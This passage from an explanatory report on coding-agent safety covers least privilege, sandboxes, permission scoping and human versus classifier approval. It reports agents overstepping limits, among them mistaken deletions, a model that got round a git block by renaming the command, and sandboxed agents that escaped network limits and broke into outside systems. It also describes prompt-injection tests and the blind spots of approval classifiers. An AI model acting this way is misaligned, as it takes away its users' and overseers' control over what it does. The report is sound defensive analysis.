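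Zhong and colleagues divided the causes among the model, the harness and the user. One report could have several causes, so the counts add up to more than 290.

| Where the cause lay | Reports | Main forms |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130), failure to follow an instruction (56), planted instructions (21) |
| Harness | 218 | Safeguards that failed or that a command could bypass (147), permission rules too loose or too strict for the task (130) |
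| User | 105 | Automatic approval of every action (80), approval of a request that did not show its effects (31) |

The most common wrong action, in 76 reports, was pursuing the wrong goal, such as deleting files the user had asked the agent to archive. In another 50, the agent pursued the right goal but went too far. One agent, told to delete only the files it had created, deleted all the project's code. Another 27 reports involved technical slips. For example, an agent trying to delete a file named `~` deleted the user's home folder, because `~` means the home folder on the command line.

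In 38 reports, the model did not follow an instruction that was in its input. In 28, the instruction was no longer in the input because the harness had shortened a long session to make it fit, a problem that a more obedient model would not fix.

The harness appearing more often than the model does not make it the main cause. A harness that runs a model's bad command can count as a cause alongside the model, and many of the 83 weaknesses were probably harness flaws that had not yet hurt anyone. People who report a problem to a tool's maker also tend to describe what the tool should have prevented. The overlap between causes is more informative, because the counts add up to 491, or about 1.7 per report, so harm often required failures in more than one place.

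The 40% unrecoverable share covers only harm that people bothered to report, so it probably overstates how often a mistake is permanent.

### Four reasons for a dangerous action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous:

- Overeagerness means that the agent has understood the goal but does more to reach it than the user would approve. One agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens.
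- In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what its action will affect. It might treat a shared database as a test copy, or a colleague's branch as its own.
- Planted instructions are commands that an attacker hides in a file or web page for the agent to read. Security researchers call this prompt injection.
- A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own, against the user's wishes.

The first two appear most often in the evidence. In the 290 reports, wrong actions outnumber planted instructions by about six to one, but the true gap could be smaller because successful attacks may go unnoticed. Agents also overstepped in UnderSpecBench and the other tests, which contained no attackers.

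It is harder to say whether overeager actions or honest mistakes are more common, because they often occur together. At PocketOS, the agent was overeager when it used a token from an unrelated file, but if its own account is right, it made an honest mistake when it assumed that the volume belonged only to staging. An agent that deletes the wrong "old branch" has also both misidentified the branch and acted without asking. Anthropic's log includes a similar case, in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and it tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only local copies.

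There is much less evidence of misalignment. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see misalignment in practice, but it was describing its own product. The benchmarks score what an agent did, so their scores can't show whether it had a hidden goal or guessed badly. Zhong and colleagues had no category for misalignment.

Deliberately getting around a rule is the hardest behaviour to classify. In one of Lim and Neo's tests, Kimi K3 acknowledged the ban on editing a locked file, wrote "I need to work around it", and tried several ways to do so. Lim and Neo also cite a later Anthropic report in which Claude Mythos 5 got past a block on the `git` command by giving the command another name. Both models were still working on the user's task, which fits overeagerness better than a separate goal, but they were not simply confused about what the user allowed.

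Training may partly explain why agents do more than they were asked. Ji and colleagues argue that rewarding models for completed tasks favours acting over asking. Moonshot suspects that training on long tasks made its Kimi K3 model too ready to make decisions on its own. Neither group has tested its explanation by training models in different ways.

A team can choose a control without knowing which of the four reasons applies, because an agent without permission to delete production data cannot delete it.

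## What does least privilege prevent, and what does it leave open?

Least privilege prevents any harm that needs a permission the agent does not have. It leaves open the harm an agent can do with the access its task requires. People often grant more access than that because they cannot predict what a task will need.

### Four principles from 1975

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles for computers that several people share. One example was an airline where booking clerks can make and cancel reservations but only boarding staff can print a flight's passenger list. Four of the principles apply directly to coding agents.

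| Principle | Meaning | Software example |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Every program and user has only the access its job needs | A program that produces sales reports uses a database account that can read orders but not change them |
| Fail-safe defaults | Nobody has access until someone grants it | The shop adds a table of refunds, and the agent cannot open it until an administrator allows it |
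| Complete mediation | The system checks every access, not just the first | The team withdraws a permission at noon, and the database refuses the agent's next command |
| Separation of privilege | A sensitive action needs two separate keys | Deleting the production database takes a developer's login and an administrator's |

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that least privilege mainly "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error", so it was never only a defence against intruders.

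They argue for fail-safe defaults because some mistakes are easier to notice than others. If an administrator forgets to grant a permission, a program stops working and somebody complains, but if the administrator forgets to forbid something, everything keeps working and the gap may stay open for years. Coding agents usually start from the wrong default. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) points out that a newly installed agent inherits the user's files, credentials and network access.

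Separation of privilege protects only as long as the credentials are kept apart. If the developer's and the administrator's logins are both stored on one laptop, an agent that can read the laptop's files has both.

### Permissions and instructions

Withholding a permission works whether or not the model obeys its written instructions, so it protects equally well against an overeager agent, an honest mistake and a planted instruction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs.

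In terms of the earlier arithmetic, least privilege lowers n, the number of risky actions. The developer whose agents run 100 risky commands a day had a 92% chance of a harmful deletion in a year. Suppose only two of those 100 commands need access to production. If the other 98 run with a token that works only in staging, the number of commands that could delete live data falls from 25,000 a year to 500, and the yearly chance falls to about 5%. The model makes as many mistakes as before, but most of them now land on test data. (This assumes that the agent has no other route to production.)

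Instructions are still useful for preferences that can't be set as permissions, such as keeping changes small. They can also save time, because an agent that has read about a restriction is less likely to keep trying a command that the database will reject.

### Narrowing one token

Suppose the online shop's cloud account holds five production databases, five staging databases and all their backups. A developer wants an agent to find out why a test of the orders page fails in staging. The next table shows the agent's token being narrowed one step at a time.

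| The token gives access to | What one mistaken command could change or delete |
|---|---|
| The whole account, with no expiry date | Any of the ten databases, and the backups |
| Staging only | Any of the five staging databases |
| One staging database | The test copy of the orders |
| The same database, read-only | Nothing |
| The same database, read-only, for one hour | Nothing, and the token stops working after the hour |

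Restricting the environment removes the largest risk, the loss of live data. Restricting the token to one database protects the test data that colleagues are using. Read-only access prevents changes, but the agent could still copy data somewhere it should not be, which matters if staging contains real customers' details.

Giving tokens a short lifetime helps protect against old ones left in forgotten files. Any program that finds a one-year token before it expires can use it. If Crane's token had expired soon after he created it, it would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it. A short lifetime hardly helps against a mistake made while the token is valid, since the PocketOS deletion took only nine seconds.

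*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes how an agent on GitHub can have more access than its task needs. One common type of broad token gives an agent about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, in every repository the user can access. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools.

Some services do not offer tokens that are narrow enough. A team can then keep the broad token in a small separate program that accepts only a few requests from the agent, such as "add this web domain". Saltzer and Schroeder called this a protected subsystem. The program has to be simple enough to check, because a flaw in it would expose the broad token's powers.

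### Separate identities and stored secrets

A narrow token is little use if the agent can also use the developer's login. If the agent has its own account, that account can have fewer permissions than the developer's, the logs show which of them ran a command, and the team can shut out the agent without shutting out the developer. At Amazon, according to the Financial Times, Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it. With its own account, Kiro could have had a narrow role even though the engineer's was too broad.

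Production credentials can stay off the developer's machine. Many teams use a deployment pipeline, which tests each change and then installs it in production. The agent writes the change, and the pipeline installs it with credentials the agent never sees. This protection fails if the agent can rewrite the pipeline's instructions, because it can then use those credentials through the pipeline. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a review of security in AI-written software, recommends deriving permissions from the task, so that an agent fixing a failing test cannot also change the pipeline.

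The same review recommends that agents hold no long-lived secrets and get a short-lived credential for each operation from a separate service. An agent that searches the disk then finds no useful credentials. But the service must be able to tell the agent from the developer. If the agent runs under the developer's login, it can probably request whatever the developer can, so the agent needs a separate account first.

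### Sandboxes

Tokens control access to databases and other services. A sandbox controls what a program can reach on and from the machine where it runs. In the Windows case, a sandbox that made the original files read-only would have stopped the script from deleting them, whatever path it took.

*Permission Denied* (2026) describes a strict design for testing agents. The operating system restricts network connections, files and administrative powers, and every program the agent starts inherits the restrictions. Before each run, automatic checks confirm that every restriction is active, and the run does not start if any is missing. These checks guard against the hidden failures Rasmussen worried about, where a defence stops working and nobody notices.

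Every useful sandbox has openings, and an agent can do harm through them. If the sandbox contains a production token and allows connections to the cloud provider, the agent can delete a remote database without touching a protected file. The sandbox doesn't prevent this even when it works as designed, because the database is outside it.

Shared services are less obvious openings. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident in which OpenAI was training and testing agents, with some of the models' safeguards turned off, in separate sandboxes that shared a service for downloading software packages. The agents used this service to communicate with one another and get past the limits on internet access. While pursuing their test tasks, and with no outside attacker directing them, they broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access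 to an OpenAI research cluster.

According to the paper, this sandbox failed because mediation was incomplete. The package service could make connections that the agents could not, and nothing checked the requests it made for them. The paper gives this explanation in response to some people's conclusion that no sandbox can hold a sufficiently capable model. The diagnosis is fair, but it was made after the incident, and a large shared service may have other gaps that nobody has found. A team can reduce its dependence on the sandbox by keeping powerful credentials out of it and opening as few connections as the task allows.

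### Rules on text and rules on effects

Many harnesses let users block commands that contain certain words, such as "drop" or "delete". These rules are easy to write but protect less than they seem to, because whoever writes them has to anticipate every command that could have the same effect, including commands with harmless names, like the one in the Prisma case.

A rule on effects, such as a database account that lacks permission to remove tables, is enforced by the system it protects, so it works however the command is worded. Rules that match the text of a command can also block harmless actions. A rule against the word "delete" might stop an agent from searching the documentation for that word.

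Lists of permitted commands follow the fail-safe default and are usually safer than lists of forbidden ones, but they can fail for the same reason. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in Claude Code. The tool asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it ran one network-testing command without asking, and an attacker could use that command to leak secrets.

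Rules on effects also miss some harmful actions. An operating system can detect that a program is about to overwrite a file, but not that the file holds the only copy of the production passwords. A database can count the rows a command would delete, but not detect whether the user wanted them deleted. The position paper calls this mismatch a semantic gap, because people state their wishes in terms of meaning while the system enforces rules about files and connections. Text rules can still catch some slips with little effort, as an extra layer in front of the permissions.

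### Why access grows too wide

The developer of a phone app knows what the app does and can list the permissions it needs in advance. An agent is given its task in a sentence, and the permissions it needs become clear only as it works. "Fix the failing test" may require a newer library, a changed setting and an extra column in the database. In Parkinson and colleagues' GitHub example, a read-only token is right for summarising issues, but the user's next task is to repair a failing build, which requires writing code. The task after that may involve another repository.

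A refusal delays the developer immediately, but excess access does no harm until there is an accident. Under a deadline, the developer widens the token's permissions, the task succeeds, and nobody has a reason to narrow them again. The allow-rules that users add to a harness can accumulate in the same way.

Parkinson and colleagues cite a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed. They also cite a vendor's analysis of several cloud services, in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. The 1% figure probably overstates the excess, because a team may need some permissions only in an emergency, such as the one to restore a backup.

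Expiry dates help because access lapses unless someone renews it, so forgotten permissions don't stay active. But if a token expires while an agent is moving data to a new database, the agent may leave the records split between the old database and the new one. For such a job, the token should outlast the slowest plausible run, or the agent should be able to resume safely.

### Can software choose the permissions?

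If people cannot set narrow permissions for every task, a program might do it for them. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) tested this in *Authority Is Not a String* with a system called CapScope. Before the agent reads any file, a separate model call uses only the user's request and the project's file names to predict which files and commands the task will need. The harness then fixes that list as an upper limit, and text the agent reads later cannot extend it.

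When the main agent hands part of the work to another agent, the second agent receives only the permissions it needs for that part. In one example, an attacker hides an instruction in a test's output, telling any agent that reads it to replace a security key in the source code. The agent that runs the tests reads the instruction but has no permission to edit source code, so the harness blocks the change even if the model tries to make it.

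The researchers tested each arrangement on five repair tasks, planting the attacker's instruction in five different places and repeating each combination three times, for 75 runs. The attacker's action ran in 3 of the 75 runs with CapScope, and in 33 to 47 with three less specific arrangements, such as a single policy for all the agents. CapScope completed 68 repairs and the others completed 68 to 72, so the added protection had little effect on the repair work. However, five small tasks are limited evidence, and the experiment tested attacks rather than honest mistakes. An agent that misunderstands the request could still damage any file on its list.

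Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, found a higher cost in a test on office work. The test used 600 task descriptions from an invented company, each with a label for the permissions it needed out of a possible 15. Noyan weighted the permissions by risk, from 1 to 3, and calculated how much of the total weight each method removed:

share removed = weight of permissions withheld ÷ weight of all permissions

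Limits based on the employee's department removed 27.9%. Adding a small model that read each task description raised this to 84.4%. The score also rises when a system withholds permissions that the task needs, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The score therefore has to be read alongside the errors on the 100 tasks that Noyan kept for testing.

| Model that chose the permissions | Tasks missing a needed permission | Tasks given an unneeded permission |
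|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, a small model trained for the job | 21% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, a general model with six examples | 11% | 42% |

A developer who gave an agent ten tasks a day would get about two wrong refusals a day at the first model's rate. Before the experiment, Noyan set a standard for real use that included wrong refusals on fewer than 10% of tasks. Neither model met the standard at any setting. Stricter settings reduced excess access but generally caused more refusals, the same trade-off people face when they set permissions by hand.

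*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds excess permissions by removing one at a time, rerunning the task in a sandbox, and checking whether the result still passes its tests. If it does, the task did not need that permission. The method is meant to catch project instruction files that mislead agents into requesting too many permissions. It would suit setting permissions for jobs that a team repeats often, because testing each permission takes an extra run. If two permissions can substitute for each other, the method could mark both as unnecessary, even though the task would fail if both were removed.

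A model can also judge each action as it comes up. According to *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), the automatic checkers in three widely used coding agents approved 54% to 93% of actions outside the scope of the user's original request. Stating the permitted scope explicitly improved the results, but doing so brings back the problem of working out the scope in advance.

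Parkinson and colleagues propose making the agent weigh the cost of access as it plans. It would start with a few permissions and borrow others for a limited time, paying from a budget that refills slowly. Powerful permissions would cost more, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The price would also rise as the agent approached a forbidden combination, such as untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send data out. If φ (phi) is the share of the forbidden combination that the agent has already had in the session,

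price multiplier = 1 / (1 − φ)

The multiplier φ is 1.5 when an agent has one of the three elements and 3 when it has two. The system refuses to grant the third. Giving a permission back does not lower φ, because whatever the agent has read stays in its input. It is unclear how well the scheme would work in practice, and nothing inherently leads a model to conserve its budget. The refusals and the budget limit would still apply, because a separate program enforces them.

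Researchers do not yet agree on how to compare these methods. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that tests should count wrong refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks a method stops. *Ajar* (2026) proposes a stricter measure, under which a perfect defence allows every action the task needs and denies all others, even harmless ones. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, translating a vague request into exact permissions that provably match it remains unsolved.

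### What OWASP and governments recommend

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, released a list of the ten main risks of AI agents on 9 December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced the list, which includes "identity and privilege abuse", where leaked credentials let agents act far beyond their intended scope. The paper gives the Replit deletion as an example of a different risk, "rogue agents". The evidence that Replit's agent had a goal of its own is weak, and a separate production database would have prevented the loss whether or not it had one.

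The list also introduced a principle of "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* defines as giving agents only the minimum autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. Unlike least privilege, which limits what an agent can reach, least agency limits how much it does without a person. An agent that works alone all night takes far more actions before anyone can notice a mistake than one that has the same token but stops after proposing a change. A team can enforce least agency through the harness, for example by capping the number of commands, but an instruction to check in regularly does not enforce it.

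Governments followed on 1 May 2026 with the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the agency wrote with five others from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes it as the first guidance on AI agents from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of those five countries, and counts more than 100 recommendations. Those on access include the following:

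- Give each agent its own identity, with its own keys.
- Limit its access to the exact resources, operations and times it needs.
- Replace permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job ends.
- Check permission at every request, not only when the agent starts.
- Prevent agents from changing their own permissions or writing to the logs.

One scenario in the guidance shows how an agent can keep access it no longer needs. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only when installing the agent. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action.

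The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Many coding agents already do riskier work, since a routine code change can affect a live service. The agencies give more than 100 recommendations but no measurements of how much each one helps, so a small team could struggle to decide where to start. Some of the advice, such as writing explicit "do-not-do" rules, works only if the model follows them.

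ABC News reported that an AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not reverse it. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) applied its guidance to the case, treating it as an agent pursuing its task in an unintended way. But if the assistant had only an ordinary customer's login, the booking system was also at fault, because it should not have let one customer remove another.

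### Harm within the agent's permissions

An agent that corrects prices in the shop's product table needs permission to change them, and that permission also lets it set every price to zero. The team can restrict the agent to the price column, to one category of products or to 50 changes an hour, and each restriction reduces the possible loss. But none of them stops the agent from entering a wrong price within those limits, because a wrong price is still a valid number in a column it may edit.

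The same limit applies to the vague requests in UnderSpecBench. An agent with permission to delete branches can delete `payments-old` when the user meant `login-old`. Bouras and colleagues also warn that CapScope does not make every permitted action safe. They recommend adding a sandbox, because even running a project's tests executes whatever code those tests contain.

Narrow permissions make the remaining risk easier to find. If an agent can change only the price column, the team knows it needs a way to check new prices and a copy of the old ones. If the agent can change anything in the account, the team needs the same protection for all ten databases and their backups.

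## Do approvals stop dangerous actions?

Approvals stop some dangerous actions, but people miss most of them when nearly every request they see is harmless. In a study by Anthropic, testers refused dangerous commands 13.6% of the time, while an automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Human approval is still useful when requests are rare, show what will happen, and come from the system where the harm would occur.

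### Why ask a second person?

A two-person rule requires two people to agree before a sensitive action goes ahead, so one person's slip, bad judgement or malice is not enough to cause harm. Armed forces use such rules for nuclear weapons, and banks use them for vaults. The rule applies the separation of privilege that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, with a different person holding each key.

Code review is a milder version. A colleague reads a developer's pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, before it goes in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that review also spreads knowledge of the code through the team. With a coding agent, the second party is usually the developer, who gets an approval prompt asking them to allow one action before it runs. The developer may know things the agent does not, such as which database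 the customers use.

All of this depends on the second person examining the request. Suppose 1 prompt in 10,000 is dangerous and each takes five seconds to read properly. The developer then spends, on average, almost 14 hours reading to find each dangerous one. Approving without reading saves time and almost never has a bad result, so people learn to stop reading. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people paid less attention to security warnings after repeated exposure. With coding agents, this is usually called approval fatigue.

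### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show that they are careless, because if only 1 prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of prompts. OpenAI reports that the automated reviewer in its Codex tool, which does not get tired, approves around 99% of the requests it handles.

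Anthropic reports that users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude proposes for a piece of work. Users are clearly willing to say no to the agent. But they reject plans for many reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of caution.

Users' settings are better evidence of fatigue. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off, and that 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its internal users allowed every command beginning with "python". That rule permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or call a cloud provider.

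### One dangerous command per session

To measure how well people catch a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The research company recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run either way.

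The testers refused the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, a model that allows or blocks proposed actions, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people refused six commands that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

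| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands. Adding a person to the classifier raises the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, because people caught about 5% of the 116 commands that the classifier missed.

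If the two checks failed independently, people would have missed the same share of those 116 commands as they did overall:

116 × (910 ÷ 1,053) ≈ 100

They actually missed 110, so they caught six, when they would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance. Some commands may have looked less alarming than others to both, which would be a mild common-cause failure. But even independent testers would have raised the total to only about 90.5%, because testers missed 86% of dangerous commands.

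If people and the classifier caught mistaken deletions at the rates in the study, approval prompts alone would cut the yearly chance of a harmful deletion from 92% to 88% for the developer whose agents run 100 risky commands a day. The classifier alone would cut it to 24%, and both together would cut it to 23%.

### How the classifier decides

The classifier belongs to auto mode, a setting in which Claude Code checks actions itself instead of prompting the user for each one. By November 2026 it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an independent guide. Anthropic describes the process roughly as follows:

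1. Fixed rules let harmless actions through, such as reading and searching files. Edits inside the project folder also pass, because the developer can review them later in Git. Auto mode ignores any user rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.
2. Everything else goes to a separate model, which gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the model looks at the same action again, this time reasoning step by step, and may allow it.
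4. The agent receives the reason for a block and can try a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve a bad command, or the results of earlier commands, where an attacker could have planted instructions. As a result, it may lack information it needs. If the agent cancels job "abc123", for instance, the classifier can't determine whether the agent got that ID from a query or made it up.

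In March 2026, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents. The quick check wrongly blocked 8.5% of them, and the two checks together only 0.4%. The classifier also missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly counted the user's request as consent. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent might overwrite the branch's history on the shared server. The request is related to the action but does not clearly authorise it. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects.

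### What a checker cannot see

Sometimes the checker lacks the rule it needs. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* reports an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 actions outside the permitted scope and blocked 19 of 52 within it. Across the three products tested, 132 of 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the results of earlier commands. For example, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files without mentioning that the agent could delete only the user's own files.

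Replacing the checker with a stronger model did not reliably help. Adding one sentence about the permitted scope cut the Claude Code checker's misses on the same recorded actions to 8%, and its wrong blocks to 2%. When the agents repeated all the tasks with that sentence in the request, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The researchers wrote those sentences from the answer key, so a busy user's version would probably be less complete. A user who states the limits before work starts may still avoid many of the actions that an approval would have to catch.

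A command's effects may also not be clear from its text, as in the Prisma case. A developer may run `make clean && make` every day to delete temporary files and rebuild a program. A file in the project determines what gets deleted, so an error in that file can make the same command delete the source code.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) present Caper, an approval system that runs each command in a sandbox first. Caper gives a second model a short report of which files the command changed, which secrets it read and which network connections it attempted. The harness then keeps or undoes the changes. The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a tool the user had asked for secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Inside Claude Code, harm occurred in 62.7% of these tasks with auto mode's own classifier and in 6.9% with Caper. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the figures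 were 14.8% and 10.0%.

Both approvers in that comparison used the same OpenAI model, so the result isolates the value of seeing an action's effects but does not measure auto mode as Anthropic ships it. The method is limited in production because the sandbox cannot undo a request that has already reached a remote service. Wu and colleagues therefore disabled the network, which would also stop an agent from doing legitimate work on a remote database.

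### How far to trust Anthropic's comparison

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results while making that product the default. The testers did not own the code and lost nothing if they approved a bad command. A developer who recognises the name of the company's only customer database might well be more careful. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

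Even if owners caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch 41%, still less than half the classifier's rate. But the study used clearly dangerous commands, so it did not test the classifier's known weakness, which is deciding what the user agreed to. Owners have their biggest advantage over the classifier in making that decision.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. It had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged, rating how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, at the level of deleting rows from a production database or worse, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode. If they kept manual approval for their riskiest work, those sessions would contain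 more harm even if approval prompts worked just as well as auto mode. The percentages also don't measure how often ordinary sessions go wrong, because they cover only flagged ones.

Tests with deliberate attacks are harder to compare with human approval, because no person was approving the actions. The safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier, Anthropic then strengthened it, and the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In another commissioned test, none of 720 attempts to hijack agents with planted instructions succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% of such attacks succeeded against the newest Claude models even without permission checks, so the classifier had little left to stop.

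Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production themselves, even though people in one study caught only one dangerous command in seven. The advice could make sense if a developer checking one important change pays more attention than a tester clicking through dozens of routine prompts, which is plausible, but the study measured only the routine prompts.

### What developers do with prompts

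Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. (They could choose more than one answer.) A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reading everything defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

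The survey respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and the testers' results suggest that people overstate how careful they are. The survey is more useful for showing which requests people think deserve attention. About 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they did not expect, while 98% were more willing to grant read-only access. If developers already sort requests this way, a tool could do some of that sorting and skip the prompts they are likely to approve with little scrutiny.

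One developer in the interviews refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued the work another way. The developer could not tell whether the new method respected the earlier refusals. Trying another method is often useful, since an agent that cannot install one library may finish the task with another. But someone who refuses to let an agent delete a database usually doesn't want it deleted by any other command either. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let people specify whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach.

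### Are fewer prompts enough?

Fatigue may not be the whole problem, because some evidence suggests that people don't make better decisions once a tool removes the routine prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

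| How the system handled permissions | Average prompts | Overreaching actions approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt for every action | 18 | 40% |
| A model removed the safe-looking ones | 10 | 46% |
| The user's own rules: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 67% |

The model passed all seven overreaching actions on to the user and removed eight of the harmless ones. People still approved nearly half of the seven, which was no better than the group that saw every prompt. The group that set its own rules did worst, mainly because its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then usually approved the action when asked.

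A session of about 11 minutes is probably too short for much fatigue, so the experiment cannot show what happens after hundreds of prompts. Yan also assigned some people directly to the third group late in recruitment, so that group's result is less certain. Some of the "overreach" was harmless or welcome, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed. But roughly a third of the people in the first two groups also approved the permanent deletion. Even a rare prompt can fail if the action sounds helpful and people have no obvious reason to refuse it.

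### Code review under a heavier load

Code review has traditionally involved fewer and larger decisions than permission prompts, but agents are increasing the number of reviews too. A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, the company was producing about three times as many pull requests as in early 2025 with only one and a half times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer had doubled.

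The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Most of the extra work went to software and to these silent approvals.

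The company saw no obvious fall in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and pull requests labelled as AI-written received slightly more human comments than comparable ones by the same author. Much of the earlier review may have been unnecessary, or the new problems may take longer to appear. Counting reversals also misses faults that developers fix with a new change, and it is a poor way to measure the risk of rare disasters.

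*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked pull requests at 224 organisations working on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no signs of AI use. The review rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, which suggests that a few very active contributors produced much of it. Among accounts that submitted unusually large numbers of changes, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

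Giving reviewers AI tools may not solve this. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no good evidence that developers who used AI for reviewing had less trouble keeping up. Heavy workloads may have led people to adopt the tools, so the comparison does not show that the tools are useless.

### Which approvals are worth keeping

An approval is worth the interruption if the average loss it prevents exceeds the cost of a person's attention. A command with the same odds and stakes as the dangerous clean-up tool would lose $200 per run on average. In Anthropic's study, people caught six of 1,053 dangerous commands that the classifier had allowed. At that rate, adding a person would save about $1.14 per prompt. A prompt that takes 30 seconds of a developer's time at $100 an hour costs 83 cents, so the approval would save only slightly more than it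 costs.

If the same mistake in staging would cost $1,000, the prompt would save less than a tenth of a cent. It would also add another harmless request, which could make the developer less likely to notice the one about production. Removing it should therefore save time and make the remaining approvals a little better. A narrow token also reduces the number of prompts, since an agent that cannot reach production needs none about changing it.

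Approvals also make sense only for actions that are sometimes right. AWS's tool can block any action that would take a service below its minimum capacity, so nobody needs to be asked. But a team may want an old production database deleted, and asking them may be the only way to find out.

The approval request should then describe the action's effect. A prompt that reads "Permanently delete the production orders database and all its backups. Last customer order: 12 seconds ago." gives a tired developer more reason to stop than one that shows only a delete command and a long volume number. Salerno and colleagues also suggest showing whether an action can be undone and how. For larger changes, reading Terraform's plan before it runs, as Grigorev does, serves the same purpose if the plan is short enough to read.

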